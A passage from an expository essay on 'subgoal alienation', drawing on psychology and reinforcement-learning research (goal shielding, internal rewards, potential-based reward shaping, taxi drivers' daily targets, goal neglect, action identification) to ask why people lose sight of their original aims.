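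The comparison with genes is weaker than it looks. A gene spreads if it tends to cause more copies of itself, and natural selection has favoured such genes for millions of years. Achieving a goal doesn't make copies of it, and often ends it. The "overall interests" that goals supposedly neglect are also unclear. If these are just the person's other goals, then her goals conflict, which nobody doubts. If they are something more, such as her considered judgment about how to live, the model is incomplete without an explanation of why people sometimes act on that judgment, as some do when they resign from law firms.

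The prediction of inconsistency is also hard to test because, as Goertzel conceded, almost any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of some goal. The prediction about attention is easier to test, but the fishing game only partly supports it. People became less sensitive to better alternatives as the net filled, but they remained more sensitive to a collapse in their current catch, which we would not expect from a process that serves only to complete the goal. Much of the evidence for unconscious goals comes from experiments that try to influence people with subtle cues, and other laboratories have failed to reproduce some of the best-known results, including one of Bargh's own. Without its claims about unconscious goals, the model could still describe how a conscious goal affects attention.

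### When persistence pays

Holton and colleagues think that psychologists have been too quick to call persistence a bias. Laboratory tasks reward people for switching goals at the right moment, but in everyday life, thinking about whether to switch also takes effort. In their review, they suggest that stable goals save mental effort, prevent interference, and sustain motivation when the rewards are out of sight. Each of these benefits is a reason to persist only under certain conditions.

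The most familiar benefit of commitment is that it saves effort. Once the lawyer has picked the firm, she can ignore every other job and learn how to do this one. Colleagues can also plan around her, and they would bear some of the burden if she kept changing her mind. Holton and colleagues expect commitment to be most useful where there are many alternatives or where information is hard to get. They concede that the effort of switching between lines of thought can't fully explain commitment, because people will happily redo all their plans for reaching a goal while refusing to reconsider the goal. For example, someone who has decided to make lasagne might drive to a distant shop for the pasta rather than cook something else.

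This defence stops working when the expected benefit of a review outweighs the time and effort it takes. Suppose that thinking it through properly would take the lawyer a weekend, and that finding out she should leave would be worth 200 weekends to her. If the chance of her reaching that conclusion is one in a thousand, the review is worth a fifth of a weekend and she is right to skip it, but if the chance is one in fifty, it is worth four weekends and she should do it. On the day her aunt's money arrives, that conclusion becomes close to certain, and the time a review takes is no longer a good reason to skip it.

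A person can save effort and still be able to quit if she compares her current goal with a stored standard, such as the rate of progress she expected, without looking at every alternative. Animals seem to decide when to leave a feeding place in roughly this way, by comparing it with the average of what they have found elsewhere. Holton and colleagues propose that people monitor their goals similarly, which would explain why the players in the fishing game noticed frustration more than temptation. This kind of check can show the lawyer that her career is stalling, but if her career is going well, she can miss that she has made no progress on her novel for years. To notice subgoal alienation, she would need to check whether the career still serves the novel. Holton and colleagues list how commitment to a goal relates to commitment to its subgoals as an open question.

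The second function of commitment is to keep out interference from temptations that are strong only when they are close. Psychologists often describe these temptations using *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward's pull falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. In a simple version, the pull equals the reward's worth divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose an evening of television is worth 6 to the lawyer and a finished chapter is worth 10, but the chapter's reward comes a day later. A week ahead, television has a pull of 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 and the chapter 10 ÷ 9 = 1.11, so she plans to write. On the evening itself, television has a pull of 6 and the chapter only 10 ÷ 2 = 5. If she reconsiders then, she will watch television and regret it. The alternative is to stick to her earlier decision because she made it in better conditions, which philosophers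 call *rational non-reconsideration*.

This gives her a way to tell when shielding has stopped being useful. A commitment should keep out preferences that appear only when the temptation is in front of her. If she still wants to leave the firm after a good night's sleep, and when she imagines leaving a year from now, the wish isn't a passing impulse. But the same narrowing of attention may keep out both kinds of preference. Someone who has trained herself not to think about quitting on bad days may not think about it on good days either, and a commitment she made to protect the novel can end up protecting the job.

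People can also persist with a goal without being strongly committed to it. Holton and colleagues cite a study in which more apathetic people persisted too long with a sequence of actions, apparently because they failed to stop at the right moment. They also cite a meta-analysis which found that people who can let go of goals tend to report less stress and unhappiness. Among people at risk of depression, however, the same ability went with more depressive symptoms. These are correlations, and someone who is already depressed may give up more easily. Still, they suggest that neither persistence nor letting go is always good.

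The third function is motivation. Some of the things people value most are too distant or vague to guide their next action. Holton and colleagues borrow an example from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who noticed that people's reasons for playing a sport differ from their reasons for taking it up. A man may join a football match for the exercise and the company, but during the match he has to want to win. A concrete goal such as scoring can keep him running when the thought of being healthy would not. If he stopped before each pass to ask what would be best for his health and his friendships, he would play badly and probably enjoy it less.

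The same goes for the lawyer's contracts, as Simmel's advice to concentrate on the next step implies. The arrangement is sound as long as pursuing the nearer goal still delivers what she adopted it for, but Holton and colleagues acknowledge that people can carry on after it has stopped doing so. A footballer who stays on the pitch with a torn ligament because his side is a goal down is no longer helping his health, and if his friends are begging him to come off, staying on does little for those friendships.

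## Why limited planning gives subgoals rewards of their own

People adopt nearer goals partly because planning every step towards a distant one soon becomes impractical. Suppose the lawyer plans the next three years by quarters. In each quarter she can work long hours at the firm, work normal hours and write in the evenings, or take unpaid leave. Three options at each of twelve steps give 3¹² = 531,441 possible sequences. If she considered one every second without sleeping, she would need about six days to get through them all.

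She can shrink the problem by fixing two waypoints, such as a year's living costs in the bank after the first year and half a draft after the second. Each year is then a separate four-step problem with 3⁴ = 81 sequences, for a total of 243 over the three years. At one sequence a second, she would finish in about four minutes. She saves so much time because she no longer has to combine every way of spending one year with every way of spending the next.

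The lawyer, like everyone else, is a *bounded agent*, one with too little memory, knowledge and computing time to work out the best action from its final goals alone.

Waypoints also rule out every sequence that doesn't pass through them. The lawyer's best plan may be to write three chapters first and use them to win a grant. That plan doesn't put a year's living costs in the bank by December, so she will never consider it, however carefully she plans each year. She could reduce this risk by comparing several waypoints. With ten candidates for each of the two waypoints, she would have 81 sequences to consider for the first year and 810 for each of the other two years. The total is 1,701, still only about a third of one per cent of the original number.

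This way of planning also makes subgoal alienation possible. When the lawyer plans her first year, she compares the 81 sequences only by how well they get her to the savings target. If she loses interest in the novel, her plan for the year stays the same unless she goes back and asks what the target was for.

### How people divide a task

*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone walking from work to the post office. She has rarely made that trip, but she knows the way to the café where she stops every morning, and the rest of the route is easier to plan from there. Going by the café may take a little longer but save some planning. The paper's theory therefore adds the number of steps in the route to the time spent planning it, and picks the subgoals that minimize the total across all the trips a person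 might have to make.

A badly chosen subgoal can also increase planning time. Correa and colleagues show this with a planner that wanders at random until it reaches its destination. Making it find a halfway point first slows it down, because it might otherwise have reached the destination by another route. More systematic planners do better with the same subgoal.

In a test of the theory, 806 people each learned to find their way around one of 30 small networks of eight places. During a trip, the screen showed only the connections from the current place. Afterwards, participants named a place they would visit on the way from one location to another, or would set as a subgoal. Their answers fitted the theory better than two rival theories that divide a network into regions. A simple rule, choosing the place that lies on the largest number of shortest routes between other places, fitted better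 still. People may use something like this rule as a mental shortcut.

The subgoals people named were only loosely related to the routes they took. When several routes were equally short, about 75 per cent of the time people had taken one through the place they later named, compared with about 70 per cent expected by chance. People can plan a trip through eight places without much help, so the experiment is better evidence of where they put subgoals than of how much they need them.

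The rule favours places that are useful for many trips. Like the lawyer's savings, such a place can be worth keeping as a subgoal after a person has dropped the goal that first led her to it.

### A reward for getting partway

A person who has chosen a subgoal still has to learn how to reach it. Someone learning to make coffee with cream gets no enjoyment until the first sip. If the sip were her only feedback, she might not know which of a dozen earlier actions had spoiled the coffee. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning*, a family of machine learning methods, deals with this by giving the learner an extra reward for reaching each subgoal, such as getting the cream into the cup. Botvinick, Niv and Barto (2008), in *Hierarchically organized behavior and its neural foundations*, applied these methods to human and animal behaviour. Researchers call the extra reward a pseudo-reward. The plainer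 term used here is *internal reward*, a reward signal that an agent's own mind attaches to reaching a subgoal, apart from any outside reward.

In these methods, the learner uses the internal reward to learn how to add cream, and the outside reward, the taste of the coffee, to decide whether to add it. As long as the two rewards stay separate, the internal reward can't make the learner prefer adding cream to drinking coffee.

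Subgoal alienation could occur if the internal reward also influenced which goals a person chose, as in the earlier example of the lawyer whose pleasure at reaching her billing target kept her going to the office on Saturdays. Evidence for this explanation would have to show that people have internal rewards and that these rewards affect which goals they choose.

### The truck and the package

In *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011) looked for internal rewards in the brain. Participants used a joystick to drive a truck to a package and then deliver it to a house. The truck turned in a random direction after every move, so steering took effort and participants had reason to want a short trip. On some trips, the package jumped to a new place before the truck reached it.

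The researchers needed to change the distance to the package without changing the length of the whole delivery, so they kept the package on an ellipse with the truck and the house at its foci. The trip from the truck to the package and then to the house is the same length wherever the package is on the ellipse. The table gives made-up distances for a package that starts eight moves from the truck and eight from the house.

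| Where the package jumps | Truck to package | Package to house | Whole trip | Expected reaction if reaching the package has an internal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the mirror-image point | 8 | 8 | 16 | None |
| Farther from the truck | 12 | 4 | 16 | Disappointment |
| Nearer to the truck | 4 | 12 | 16 | Pleasant surprise |

Someone who cared only about the delivery would have no reason to react to any of these jumps.

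In the first experiment, nine people made about 190 deliveries each, at ten cents a delivery, while the researchers recorded electrical activity from their scalps. Jumps away from the truck produced a more negative voltage than mirror-image jumps did. The difference resembled a response that researchers often see after bad news about a reward. In the second experiment, 30 people did a similar task in a brain scanner. The farther the package moved from the truck, the more activity increased in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. A smaller scanning study of 14 people used jumps toward the truck and found a response in the right nucleus accumbens but not the left. The nucleus accumbens often reacts to unexpectedly good rewards.

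A package that jumps also attracts attention. Mirror-image jumps partly control for this, and jumps in general had the opposite effect on the voltage in the scalp recordings, so attention alone seems unlikely to explain the result.

Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues also tested whether the reward for reaching a subgoal affected people's choices. They showed 22 people two packages at a time and asked which they would rather deliver. If reaching a package were rewarding in itself, people should have favored the nearer one. Participants strongly preferred the shorter total trip, and the distance to the package made no detectable difference, even when the two trips were similar in length. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a slight preference. But the result is what we would expect if internal rewards help people carry out a plan without affecting what they want.

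### Is it really a reward?

In a follow-up study, *Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues scanned another 30 people while the package jumped toward the truck. Activity increased in much the same part of the frontal lobes as it had for jumps away from the truck. The brain can use a signal that increases for both good news and bad to detect that something important has changed, but not to decide whether to repeat what it just did. The nucleus accumbens didn't respond this time, which casts doubt on the finding from the 14 people.

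In their next experiment, with 40 people, the jumps changed both the distance to the package and the length of the whole trip. The frontal area responded to the change in trip length but not to the change in distance to the package. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the brain may follow whichever level of the task people are paying attention to. They acknowledge that they may also have missed a weaker response, because the two distances tended to change together. They contrast their result with an experiment by Carlos Diuk and colleagues (2013), who gave people information about the two levels separately and found responses to both at once in a deeper area called the ventral striatum.

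There is therefore fairly good evidence that people's brains track progress toward a subgoal, but it is less clear that this tracking works as a reward. If attention does decide which level the brain follows, the lawyer's brain may follow her hours instead of her novel, because her firm reports her hours every month and nobody reports on the novel. The truck experiments can't show what would happen to her in the long run, because participants always needed the package to make the delivery. To test for subgoal alienation, researchers could stop paying for deliveries after many hours of practice and see whether people still fetched the package.

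### Going in circles for a bonus

If an internal reward also influenced the choice between goals, an agent could keep repeating a subgoal instead of finishing its task. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a house, where its journey ends, and its designer adds a bonus of 1 for each arrival at a waypoint along the road. The designer expects the agent to collect 11, but it can step away from the waypoint and back to collect another 1. Twelve arrivals give it 12 before it even reaches the house. With unlimited time, it can always gain by repeating the loop once more before finishing, so the bonus gives it a reason to loop forever. People do a harmless version of this when they add a finished task to a to-do list just to cross it off.

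Being more far-sighted can lead an agent into this trap. Far-sightedness in these models is a number between 0 and 1 called γ (gamma), which is the present worth of a reward of 1 that comes one step later. Suppose the agent is at the waypoint, the house is four steps away, and circling back to the waypoint takes two steps. If γ is 0.9, going to the house is worth 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3, and circling forever is worth about 4.7, so the agent goes to the house. If γ is 0.99, going to the house is worth about 9.7 and circling forever is worth about 49.7, so the agent keeps circling.

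Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe to add. The safe ones have the form

bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state).

A *state* is a situation the agent can be in, such as standing at the waypoint. Each move takes the agent from the *present state* to the *next state*. Φ (phi) is the *potential*, a number the designer gives to each state, perhaps a higher one for states closer to the house. γ is the same number as before. The agent receives this bonus, which can be negative, on every move in addition to its ordinary rewards.

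To see what this does to the loop, let Φ be 1 at the waypoint and 0 everywhere else, and let γ be 1:

- Arriving at the waypoint earns 1 × 1 − 0 = 1.
- Leaving it earns 1 × 0 − 1 = −1.
- Going round once earns −1 + 1 = 0.

The agent can circle as often as it likes and gain nothing, while the house is still worth 10.

The same thing happens on longer routes. Suppose the agent moves from state A to B and then to C. The bonus for its second move comes one step later, so it counts only γ times as much, and the total is

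[γΦ(B) − Φ(A)] + γ[γΦ(C) − Φ(B)] = γ²Φ(C) − Φ(A).

The potential of B has cancelled out, and on a longer route the potential of every state in the middle cancels the same way, leaving only the first and last. All the agent's possible plans start from the same state, so Φ(A) is the same for each. If γ is below 1, the last term shrinks toward zero as the route gets longer. If γ is 1, the argument also requires that journeys eventually end, and the designer sets the potential of the end state to 0. Either way, the bonuses change every plan's total by the same amount, so the plan that was best without them is still best.

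*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a kind of converse. Apart from rescaling all the rewards, any other change to them can make a worse plan look best in some environment, so a designer who wants to make such a change needs to know more about the environment. The paper traces some well-known faults in earlier bonus schemes to bonuses that broke this rule. Designers can still reward subgoals, and Ng and colleagues give methods for building a potential out of them. The theorem guarantees only that the best plan stays best. A bounded agent may never find that plan, and a later section describes a proof that such an agent can sometimes do better with goals other than its designer's.

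There is no particular reason to think that people's feelings about their subgoals follow this formula. It would require losing progress to feel as bad as gaining it felt good, which may be roughly true of savings. More strangely, it would require the lawyer to feel slightly worse every month that her savings sat unused. If γ is 0.9, each step the agent stays at the waypoint gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, and over an endless stay these penalties have a discounted sum of −1.

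Suppose she doesn't. Spending the savings then feels like a loss of 1, while keeping them feels like no loss. She will spend them on the novel only if she values it at more than 1, although with the monthly charge any positive value would have been enough. She could reach her savings target and still be unable to bring herself to use the money, even if she had never gone in circles. Nobody has measured people's feelings closely enough to tell whether this happens.

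### Taxi drivers and the day's takings

The best-known debate about whether a subgoal misleads workers concerns New York taxi drivers. A driver presumably wants to earn a decent living without spending all his time in the cab. He can't plan a year of shifts, so he might aim to earn a certain amount each day and then go home.

Suppose the driver's daily target is $240. On a busy day, when he makes $40 an hour, he stops after six hours. On a quiet day, when he makes $20 an hour, he needs twelve. He works fewer hours on the day when driving pays more, and makes $480 in 18 hours. He would have made $540 in the same time by working nine hours each day, or $600 by working twelve hours on the busy day and six on the quiet one.

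Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997) reported evidence of this pattern in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*. Drivers' hourly earnings tended to stay high or low throughout a day but did not predict the next day's earnings, so a driver having a good day had good reason to keep working. In two of the three sets of records, drivers worked significantly fewer hours when they were earning more per hour. For inexperienced drivers, a 10 per cent increase in hourly earnings went with roughly a 10 per cent cut in hours, about what a fixed daily target would produce. In some of the records, experienced drivers showed less of this pattern. They may have learned not to follow targets, or the drivers who followed them may have been more likely to leave the trade.

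The economist Henry Farber disagreed in a series of papers. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* he argued that one good day makes little difference to a driver's long-run income. A driver without a target should therefore decide when to stop mainly by how long he has worked, and much less by how much he has earned so far.

Farber (2008), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, then looked for the targets themselves, using a model in which each driver could have an income level that affected when he stopped. He found that drivers might have such targets, but that each driver's target varied a lot from day to day, and most shifts ended before the driver reached it. A target like that would be of little use for planning, and it couldn't explain why most drivers stop when they do.

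Farber later obtained records of every New York cab trip from 2009 to 2013, about 900 million according to Decision Science News, and drew a sample from them. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* he reports that drivers tended to work more when they could earn more, whether or not they could have predicted the increase. Only about an eighth of the variation in earnings was unpredictable, so surprises could do little to push drivers past an earnings target. Farber also found that there were fewer cabs in the rain, but drivers earned no more per hour than in dry weather. This contradicts the theory that rain brings so many passengers that drivers reach their targets early and go home. He concluded that there are fewer cabs because driving in the rain is less pleasant.

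An overall tendency to work more on good days seems to count against daily targets, but it doesn't rule out some effect of the money a driver has just made. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin had proposed in 2006 that drivers compare both their income and their hours with a target, so income alone need not determine when they stop. In *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, Thakral and Tô (2021) looked at when during the shift the money came in. They found that higher earnings made drivers stop sooner, and that recent earnings had a stronger effect than earlier ones.

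A fixed target can't explain that difference, because $50 earned in the morning brings a driver as close to a $240 target as $50 earned in the last hour. Thakral and Tô suggest that drivers compare their earnings with an expectation that adjusts after a delay. By evening, a driver who did well in the morning has come to expect a good day, so the morning's money no longer makes him feel that he has done enough, though an unexpectedly good fare late in the shift still can. Thakral and Tô think this reconciles the two sides of the debate.

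For most drivers, a daily target does not seem to have displaced the wider aim of earning a good living for reasonable hours. Some probably lost money by stopping early on good days, especially the inexperienced drivers in the 1997 study. Even they may have been following a rule of thumb without realising what it cost them, as the absent-minded chocolate earners seem to have done. Trip records show when a driver went home but not why. The evidence for subgoal alienation would be stronger if a driver agreed that he could earn more in the same hours and still wanted to make his $240 every day.

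## How people lose sight of a goal they still remember

A taxi driver who goes home once he has made $240 may not think about his wider goal, a decent living for reasonable hours, when he decides to stop, even though he could state it if a passenger asked. People who say that someone has "lost sight" of a goal could mean this or either of two other failures of memory.

The lawyer might forget the goal itself and be surprised when a friend mentions, ten years later, the novel she had planned to write. People often forget errands this way, but she seems unlikely to forget something she once arranged her life around. She might instead remember the novel but not think of it when it should affect a decision, such as whether to take a case that will fill every weekend until June. Or she might remember the subgoal but forget the reason for it, so that she knows she means to stay until she has saved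 a certain sum but no longer knows what the money was for.

### Knowing the rule and ignoring it

The best laboratory evidence concerns *goal neglect*, which Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, define as disregarding part of a task despite having understood and remembered it. Neuropsychologists first saw it in people with damage to the brain's frontal lobes. Duncan and Baddeley, in *The central executive component of working memory*, recall a patient who was given scissors and string and asked not to cut yet. The patient started cutting at once and, when someone pointed out the mistake, kept cutting while saying, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it."

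Duncan and Baddeley wanted to know whether healthy people do anything similar. In their task, thirteen pairs of characters appeared side by side, one pair every 0.4 seconds. At the start, people were told to watch either the left or the right side, read the letters there aloud, and ignore the numbers. Between the tenth and eleventh pairs, a plus or minus sign appeared. A plus meant they should watch the right side for the rest of the trial, and a minus meant the left.

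Of 90 adults aged 29 to 47, 15 ignored the signs throughout the first twelve trials. Fourteen of them stayed on the side where they had begun. All 15 explained the rule correctly both before the test and after those twelve trials, and slips of paper on the table showed which sign went with which side. Sixty people began following the rule within the first four trials and 14 more within the next four, but only one of the remaining 16 did so in the last four. Once people had got it right, they rarely went wrong again.

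Seven of these 15 people soon started to follow the rule after the experimenters asked everyone to repeat it and began asking half of them after each trial which sign they had seen. This suggests that at least those seven could switch sides in time, even though the signs passed quickly. In a later experiment with 41 people aged 60 to 70, everyone eventually followed the rule after the experimenter pointed out their mistakes. They had also had 24 trials of practice by then, but practice alone had done little to help the younger people who didn't follow the rule at first.

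Neglect was more common among people who did badly on a test of unfamiliar problems with shapes. The correlation was 0.38 in the first group and 0.54 in the older one, where vocabulary size made almost no difference. Nobody who scored more than one standard deviation above average on this test neglected the signs, although few people scored that high. Five of seven patients with frontal damage neglected them. If the same weakness caused subgoal alienation, successful lawyers would be among the least likely to suffer from it. Even they might lose track of a few instructions, though, because a career involves far more than the three in the laboratory task.

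Extra requirements do make neglect more likely. Duncan and Baddeley asked 38 people to press a key whenever a dot appeared, as well as following the letters. In the first twelve trials, people who were told about the dots before the letter task missed an average of 3.2 dots, compared with 6.6 for those told afterwards, not counting a second dot that appeared only occasionally. The groups were small, and Duncan and Baddeley recommend repeating the experiment.

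Extra instructions can make people neglect the rules they need, even if they never have to carry out the extra ones. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes an experiment from 2008 in which two groups did the same task, but one had also learned the rules for another kind of trial and was then told that no such trials would come up. That group neglected more of the rules it did need. In their own experiments, Bhandari and Duncan found that extra rules caused neglect only when they belonged to the same part of the task as the neglected rule, and that neglect set in over the first few trials, while people were still working out how to apply their instructions.

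If careers work the same way, the lawyer's first months at the firm would matter most, because that is when she works out her routine and whether the novel has a place in it. Keeping the novel separate from her legal work, perhaps by writing on Sunday mornings, might stop the firm's demands from crowding it out. Duncan and colleagues also list conditions that bring on neglect, including novelty, weak feedback about errors, and several requirements at once. A lawyer who isn't writing gets very little feedback about it. But by her tenth year the work is hardly new, and Goertzel's acquaintances lost interest in their other goals gradually, whereas neglect appears within minutes. Goal neglect could more easily explain why a lawyer never starts her novel than why she stops caring about it.

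### Reading the word instead of the colour

Other researchers have studied briefer lapses with the Stroop task, in which people see the name of a colour and must say what colour the letters are. If the word GREEN appears in blue, the right answer is "blue", but most people find it hard not to read the word. Michael Kane and Randall Engle (2003) varied how often the word and the colour matched. When they seldom match, almost every word reminds people of the instruction. When they usually match, people who slip into reading the words will still be right most of the time, so they have to keep the instruction in mind with few reminders to get the occasional mismatch right.

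Kane and Engle compared people with different *working-memory capacity*, the ability to hold on to information despite distractions. A common test of it asks people to remember a series of letters while doing sums. When most of the words matched, people with low capacity made more mistakes than people with high capacity. When most didn't match, the difference was smaller and less consistent. The low-capacity group seems to have relied on the mismatches to remind them what they were doing.

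In the first experiment of *Once established, goal reminders provide long-lasting and cumulative benefits*, Hood, Charbonneau and Hutchison (2022) tested 104 students on 384 words, three quarters of which matched. Students with greater working-memory capacity tended to make fewer extra errors on the mismatched words. The correlation was −0.42 in one condition and −0.30 in the other, so capacity accounted for about 18% and 9% of the variation in these errors.

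Losing the goal explains only part of the difference between people. People with low capacity were also slower when they answered correctly, which Kane and Engle put down to trouble settling the conflict between the word and the colour. Hood and colleagues report that a reanalysis of several earlier experiments found no strong or consistent support for another explanation, that a run of matching words gets people into a fast rhythm which a mismatch then upsets. Morey and colleagues (2012), in *Goal-neglect links Stroop interference with working memory capacity*, likewise conclude that the link with working memory comes mainly from differences in how well people keep a goal active.

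These lapses resemble everyday slips. *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour* gives the example of someone who turns on a computer to pay the bills, sees the email, and starts answering messages. Paying the bills still matters more to this person than the messages do, and a warning from the electricity company would be enough to remind them. In much the same way, the lawyer might open her laptop on Sunday to work on her novel and spend the morning on a client's contract. If that is all that has happened, the contract hasn't replaced the novel as her goal.

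### A new account of what one is doing

*Action identification theory*, developed by the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner, may explain how a lapse of attention could turn into a change of goal. It starts from the fact that people can describe any action in several ways. The lawyer at her desk is moving a comma, drafting a contract, earning her salary and paying for a novel. One description is at a higher level than another if it makes sense to say she does the first by doing the second. For example, she pays for the novel by earning her salary.

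Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues (1984), in *The Emergence of Action*, set out three principles:

- People steer an action by whichever description of it is uppermost in their minds.
- When a higher and a lower description are both available, the higher one tends to take over.
- When people can't carry out the action with the higher description in mind, they drop to a lower one.

An inexperienced cook who thinks only about making dinner may fail, because she also needs to think about boiling the water and perhaps about where to find the kettle. Once she can manage these details, she thinks about a larger action again. But the same details can belong to many larger actions, so she may not return to the one she started with. Wegner and colleagues give the example of a man leaving for work who finds his front door stuck. For a moment he thinks only about opening the door. Then he feels the fresh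 air come in, decides that he is airing the house, and opens a window too.

The lawyer could go through the same process over a year. She starts the job to pay for her novel, but the first contracts are hard and she has to think about clauses. Once the work gets easier, the firm gives her other ways to describe it, such as beating the other side or becoming a partner, while nothing in the office reminds her of the novel. She would remember her original reason if someone asked for it, but if they asked what she was doing, she would no longer say she was paying for her novel.

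An earlier study by Wegner, Vallacher and Kelly found a sequence like this in people getting married. The researchers telephoned people at different stages and asked how well each of 30 descriptions fitted what they were doing. A month before the wedding, people favoured descriptions such as "expressing my love". The day before, they favoured ones about hiring a photographer and getting a special outfit, and a month afterwards, "getting problems". These descriptions may simply have been accurate, since weddings involve photographers and marriages involve problems, so Wegner and colleagues tested the idea with experiments.

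In the first study, 61 students listed either things they did as part of going to college, such as studying, or things they did as a result of it, such as preparing for a career. They then read a made-up newspaper article about research on college graduates. Half read that going to college improves a person's sex life, and half read that college makes it worse. Students who had listed things they did as part of going to college believed the article more, whichever version they read.

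The effect was moderate: calculated from the published statistics, the type of list accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in belief. Because every student made one list or the other, it's unclear which list was responsible. Thinking about details may have made people more open to a new account, or thinking about results may have reminded them what college was for and made them harder to persuade. Either explanation would fit the theory, but the second would give more reason to hope that a reminder of the original purpose can protect it. Believing that college affects one's sex life is also very different from going to college for that reason.

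The second experiment tested whether a new account changes what people do. Some participants drank coffee from ordinary cups and others from unwieldy ones, which made them attend to the details of drinking. The researchers then suggested to some that drinking coffee was a way of seeking stimulation and to others that it was a way of avoiding it. People with the unwieldy cups accepted the suggestion more readily. They then turned the volume of their music up if they had come to see themselves as seeking stimulation, and down if they had come to see themselves as avoiding it.

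Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a new purpose arising from an old activity. The coffee drinkers behaved as though they had acquired a new goal. But the experimenter supplied it, they gave up nothing for it, and it didn't compete with whatever they had wanted from the coffee. The lawyer's new purpose would have to last for years and outweigh the novel, though her colleagues would help sustain it by repeating the suggestion every working day.

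### Forgetting why

Many popular accounts of subgoal alienation assume that people forget why they adopted a subgoal. Morey and colleagues open with the familiar case of someone who walks into a room and can't remember what she came for. She notices at once because she has no other reason to be there. But a job that pays well and wins respect gives a person plenty of reasons to be there, so she could lose the original one without noticing anything wrong.

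None of the evidence on goal neglect or action identification shows that people forget their original reason for doing something. Participants who neglected a rule could still state it. The wedding interviews asked people what they were doing, not why they had first decided to marry. The students and the coffee drinkers accepted a new account of their actions, but nobody checked whether they had forgotten the old one. The idea that people stay in jobs for years because they have forgotten why they took them is therefore a conjecture. Yudkowsky's doubts about people losing track of their own plans also seem strongest on this point.

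To test this directly, researchers could ask people starting a job to write down what they wanted from it, ask again five years later, and compare the answers. If the answers differed, they could show people what they had first written. Someone who had only forgotten might say, "Of course, the novel," and start planning her resignation. Someone whose goals had changed would recognise her old answer and stay in the job. The two tests described earlier, outcome devaluation and contingency degradation, can't distinguish these cases. A woman who has forgotten what her savings were for won't resign when the novel loses its appeal or when her aunt's money arrives, because she no longer connects either event with her job.

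However, subgoal alienation can happen without forgetting. In Goertzel's definition, the person abandons the parent goal, which she can do while still remembering it. The new partner who gave up her evenings still wants to write and knows why she joined the firm.

### What reminders do

Hood and colleagues tested whether reminders prevent lapses in the Stroop task. In an earlier version of the experiment, by Hood and Hutchison (2021), some students stopped after every twelve words to say aloud that the goal was to name the colour, not the word. Working-memory capacity predicted errors among students who only rested every 60 words, but not among those who said the reminder. A third group stopped to say that the task was for their psychology class, and their results didn't differ reliably from those of the reminder group. The more frequent pauses may therefore have been enough to produce the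 effect without a reminder of the goal.

The 2022 experiments put 24 words between statements, to give people more time to lose the goal. In the first, every student sometimes said the reminder and sometimes said the sentence about the class, and the reminder made no reliable difference. In the second, 99 students said only the reminder and 100 only the other sentence. Working-memory capacity still predicted errors in the group without reminders (a correlation of −0.40), but barely did in the reminder group (−0.05). People with low capacity benefited most, and the average effect was small. The benefit lasted through all 24 words, which probably took about a minute, and it grew as the task went on.

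Hood and colleagues suggest that the mixture of statements in the first experiment taught people to disregard both kinds. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and it would be more convincing if another laboratory found the same pattern. If they are right, a reminder mixed with irrelevant messages may have very little effect. For example, the lawyer could soon stop noticing a note about the novel if it hung beside the fire regulations on the office noticeboard.

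The letter experiments suggest that people also need to hear when they are failing. Eight of the 15 people who ignored the plus and minus signs still didn't promptly follow them after repeating the rule, whereas everyone in the older group succeeded after the experimenter began pointing out mistakes. The lawyer may tell people at every party that she is saving up to write and still not write. She would find it harder to ignore a friend who asked each month how many pages she had written.

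These reminders, however, were about the rules of a task, not the reason for doing it. The closest thing to a reminder of purpose is the question about jokes, which nearly stopped people from overearning. But those people had only a few minutes of earning ahead of them and no reason to want more jokes than they could enjoy. No comparable evidence shows what such a question would do for someone who has spent ten years becoming good at her job and likes being good at it.

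Thinking about an activity's purpose can also make people do it worse or enjoy it less. Vallacher and Wegner's third principle implies that a lawyer who keeps her mind on the novel while drafting a difficult contract may draft it badly, just as the inexperienced cook who thinks only of dinner spoils it. Thinking about the purpose also made the activity less appealing to the children who heard that carrots would help them read and to the people who thought about the later benefits of a news programme. The lawyer may well enjoy her job less if she reminds herself every hour that it is only for the money.

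Whether she should mind depends on how much longer she needs the job. If she has five more years of saving ahead, she would be making those years harder to get through. In the last few months, enjoying the job a little less might make it easier to leave. She can avoid most of the lost enjoyment by not thinking about the novel in the middle of a contract. A good time to think about it is when a partner offers her a new case, because her answer will decide whether she has any evenings left for writing.

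## Games, scores and streaks

People who play games put their reasons for playing aside, and a game works only if they do. The philosopher Bernard Suits explained why in *The Grasshopper* (1978). A game starts with a goal that anyone could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a small ball into a hole in the ground. The efficient way to do this is to carry the ball over and drop it in, but the rules of golf forbid that and make players hit the ball with a club from hundreds of yards away. Golfers accept the less efficient method because without it they couldn't play golf. Suits called playing a game "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

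Each part of the definition excludes something. A commuter in a traffic jam faces obstacles, but she didn't choose them. A driver who keeps to the speed limit accepts a slower trip to work, but she does it for safety, not for the sake of driving slowly. Chess is a harder case, since checkmate seems to mean nothing apart from the rules. Suits replied that anyone can arrange the pieces in checkmate without playing, and chess players choose not to get there that way. Children playing house fit the definition less well, because they aren't trying to reach any particular result.

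In ordinary planning, an easier way to reach a goal is an improvement, but in a game it can make the activity pointless. A golfer who could hole the ball from anywhere with one stroke would soon have no reason to play.

### Wanting to win for the sake of trying

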